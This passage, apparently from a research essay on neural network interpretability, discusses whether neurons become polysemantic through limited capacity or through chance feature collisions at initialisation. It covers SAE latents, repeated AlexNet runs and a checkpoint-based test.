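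Even a perfect list of features would not show whether individual neurons are polysemantic. Xu, Ge and their colleagues mostly study the residual stream or the output of a whole layer, where the architecture gives individual axes no special role. An SAE is also designed to separate features that share neurons. If its latents become more monosemantic during the network's training, the neurons may have become more monosemantic too, or the features may have become easier to separate while the neurons stayed polysemantic.

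### Capacity or chance

The observations also don't show whether neurons become polysemantic because the network has too few neurons or because features happened to collide at the start of training. The repeated AlexNet runs had similar numbers of detectors despite different starting weights, which fits both explanations. Networks of the same size trained on the same data have the same shortage of neurons and the same expected number of collisions. The wider layer doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because additional neurons both make room for more features and make collisions less likely.

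Researchers could use checkpoints to test whether a collision at initialisation caused two features to share a neuron, by tracing polysemantic neurons back through training. If it did, both features should already be unusually strongly tied to the neuron in the first checkpoints. If one of them becomes tied to it only late in training, after the network has learned many other features, a collision is an unlikely cause. Early ties for both features would be less conclusive, because even when a network has too few neurons, chance can determine which features share one.
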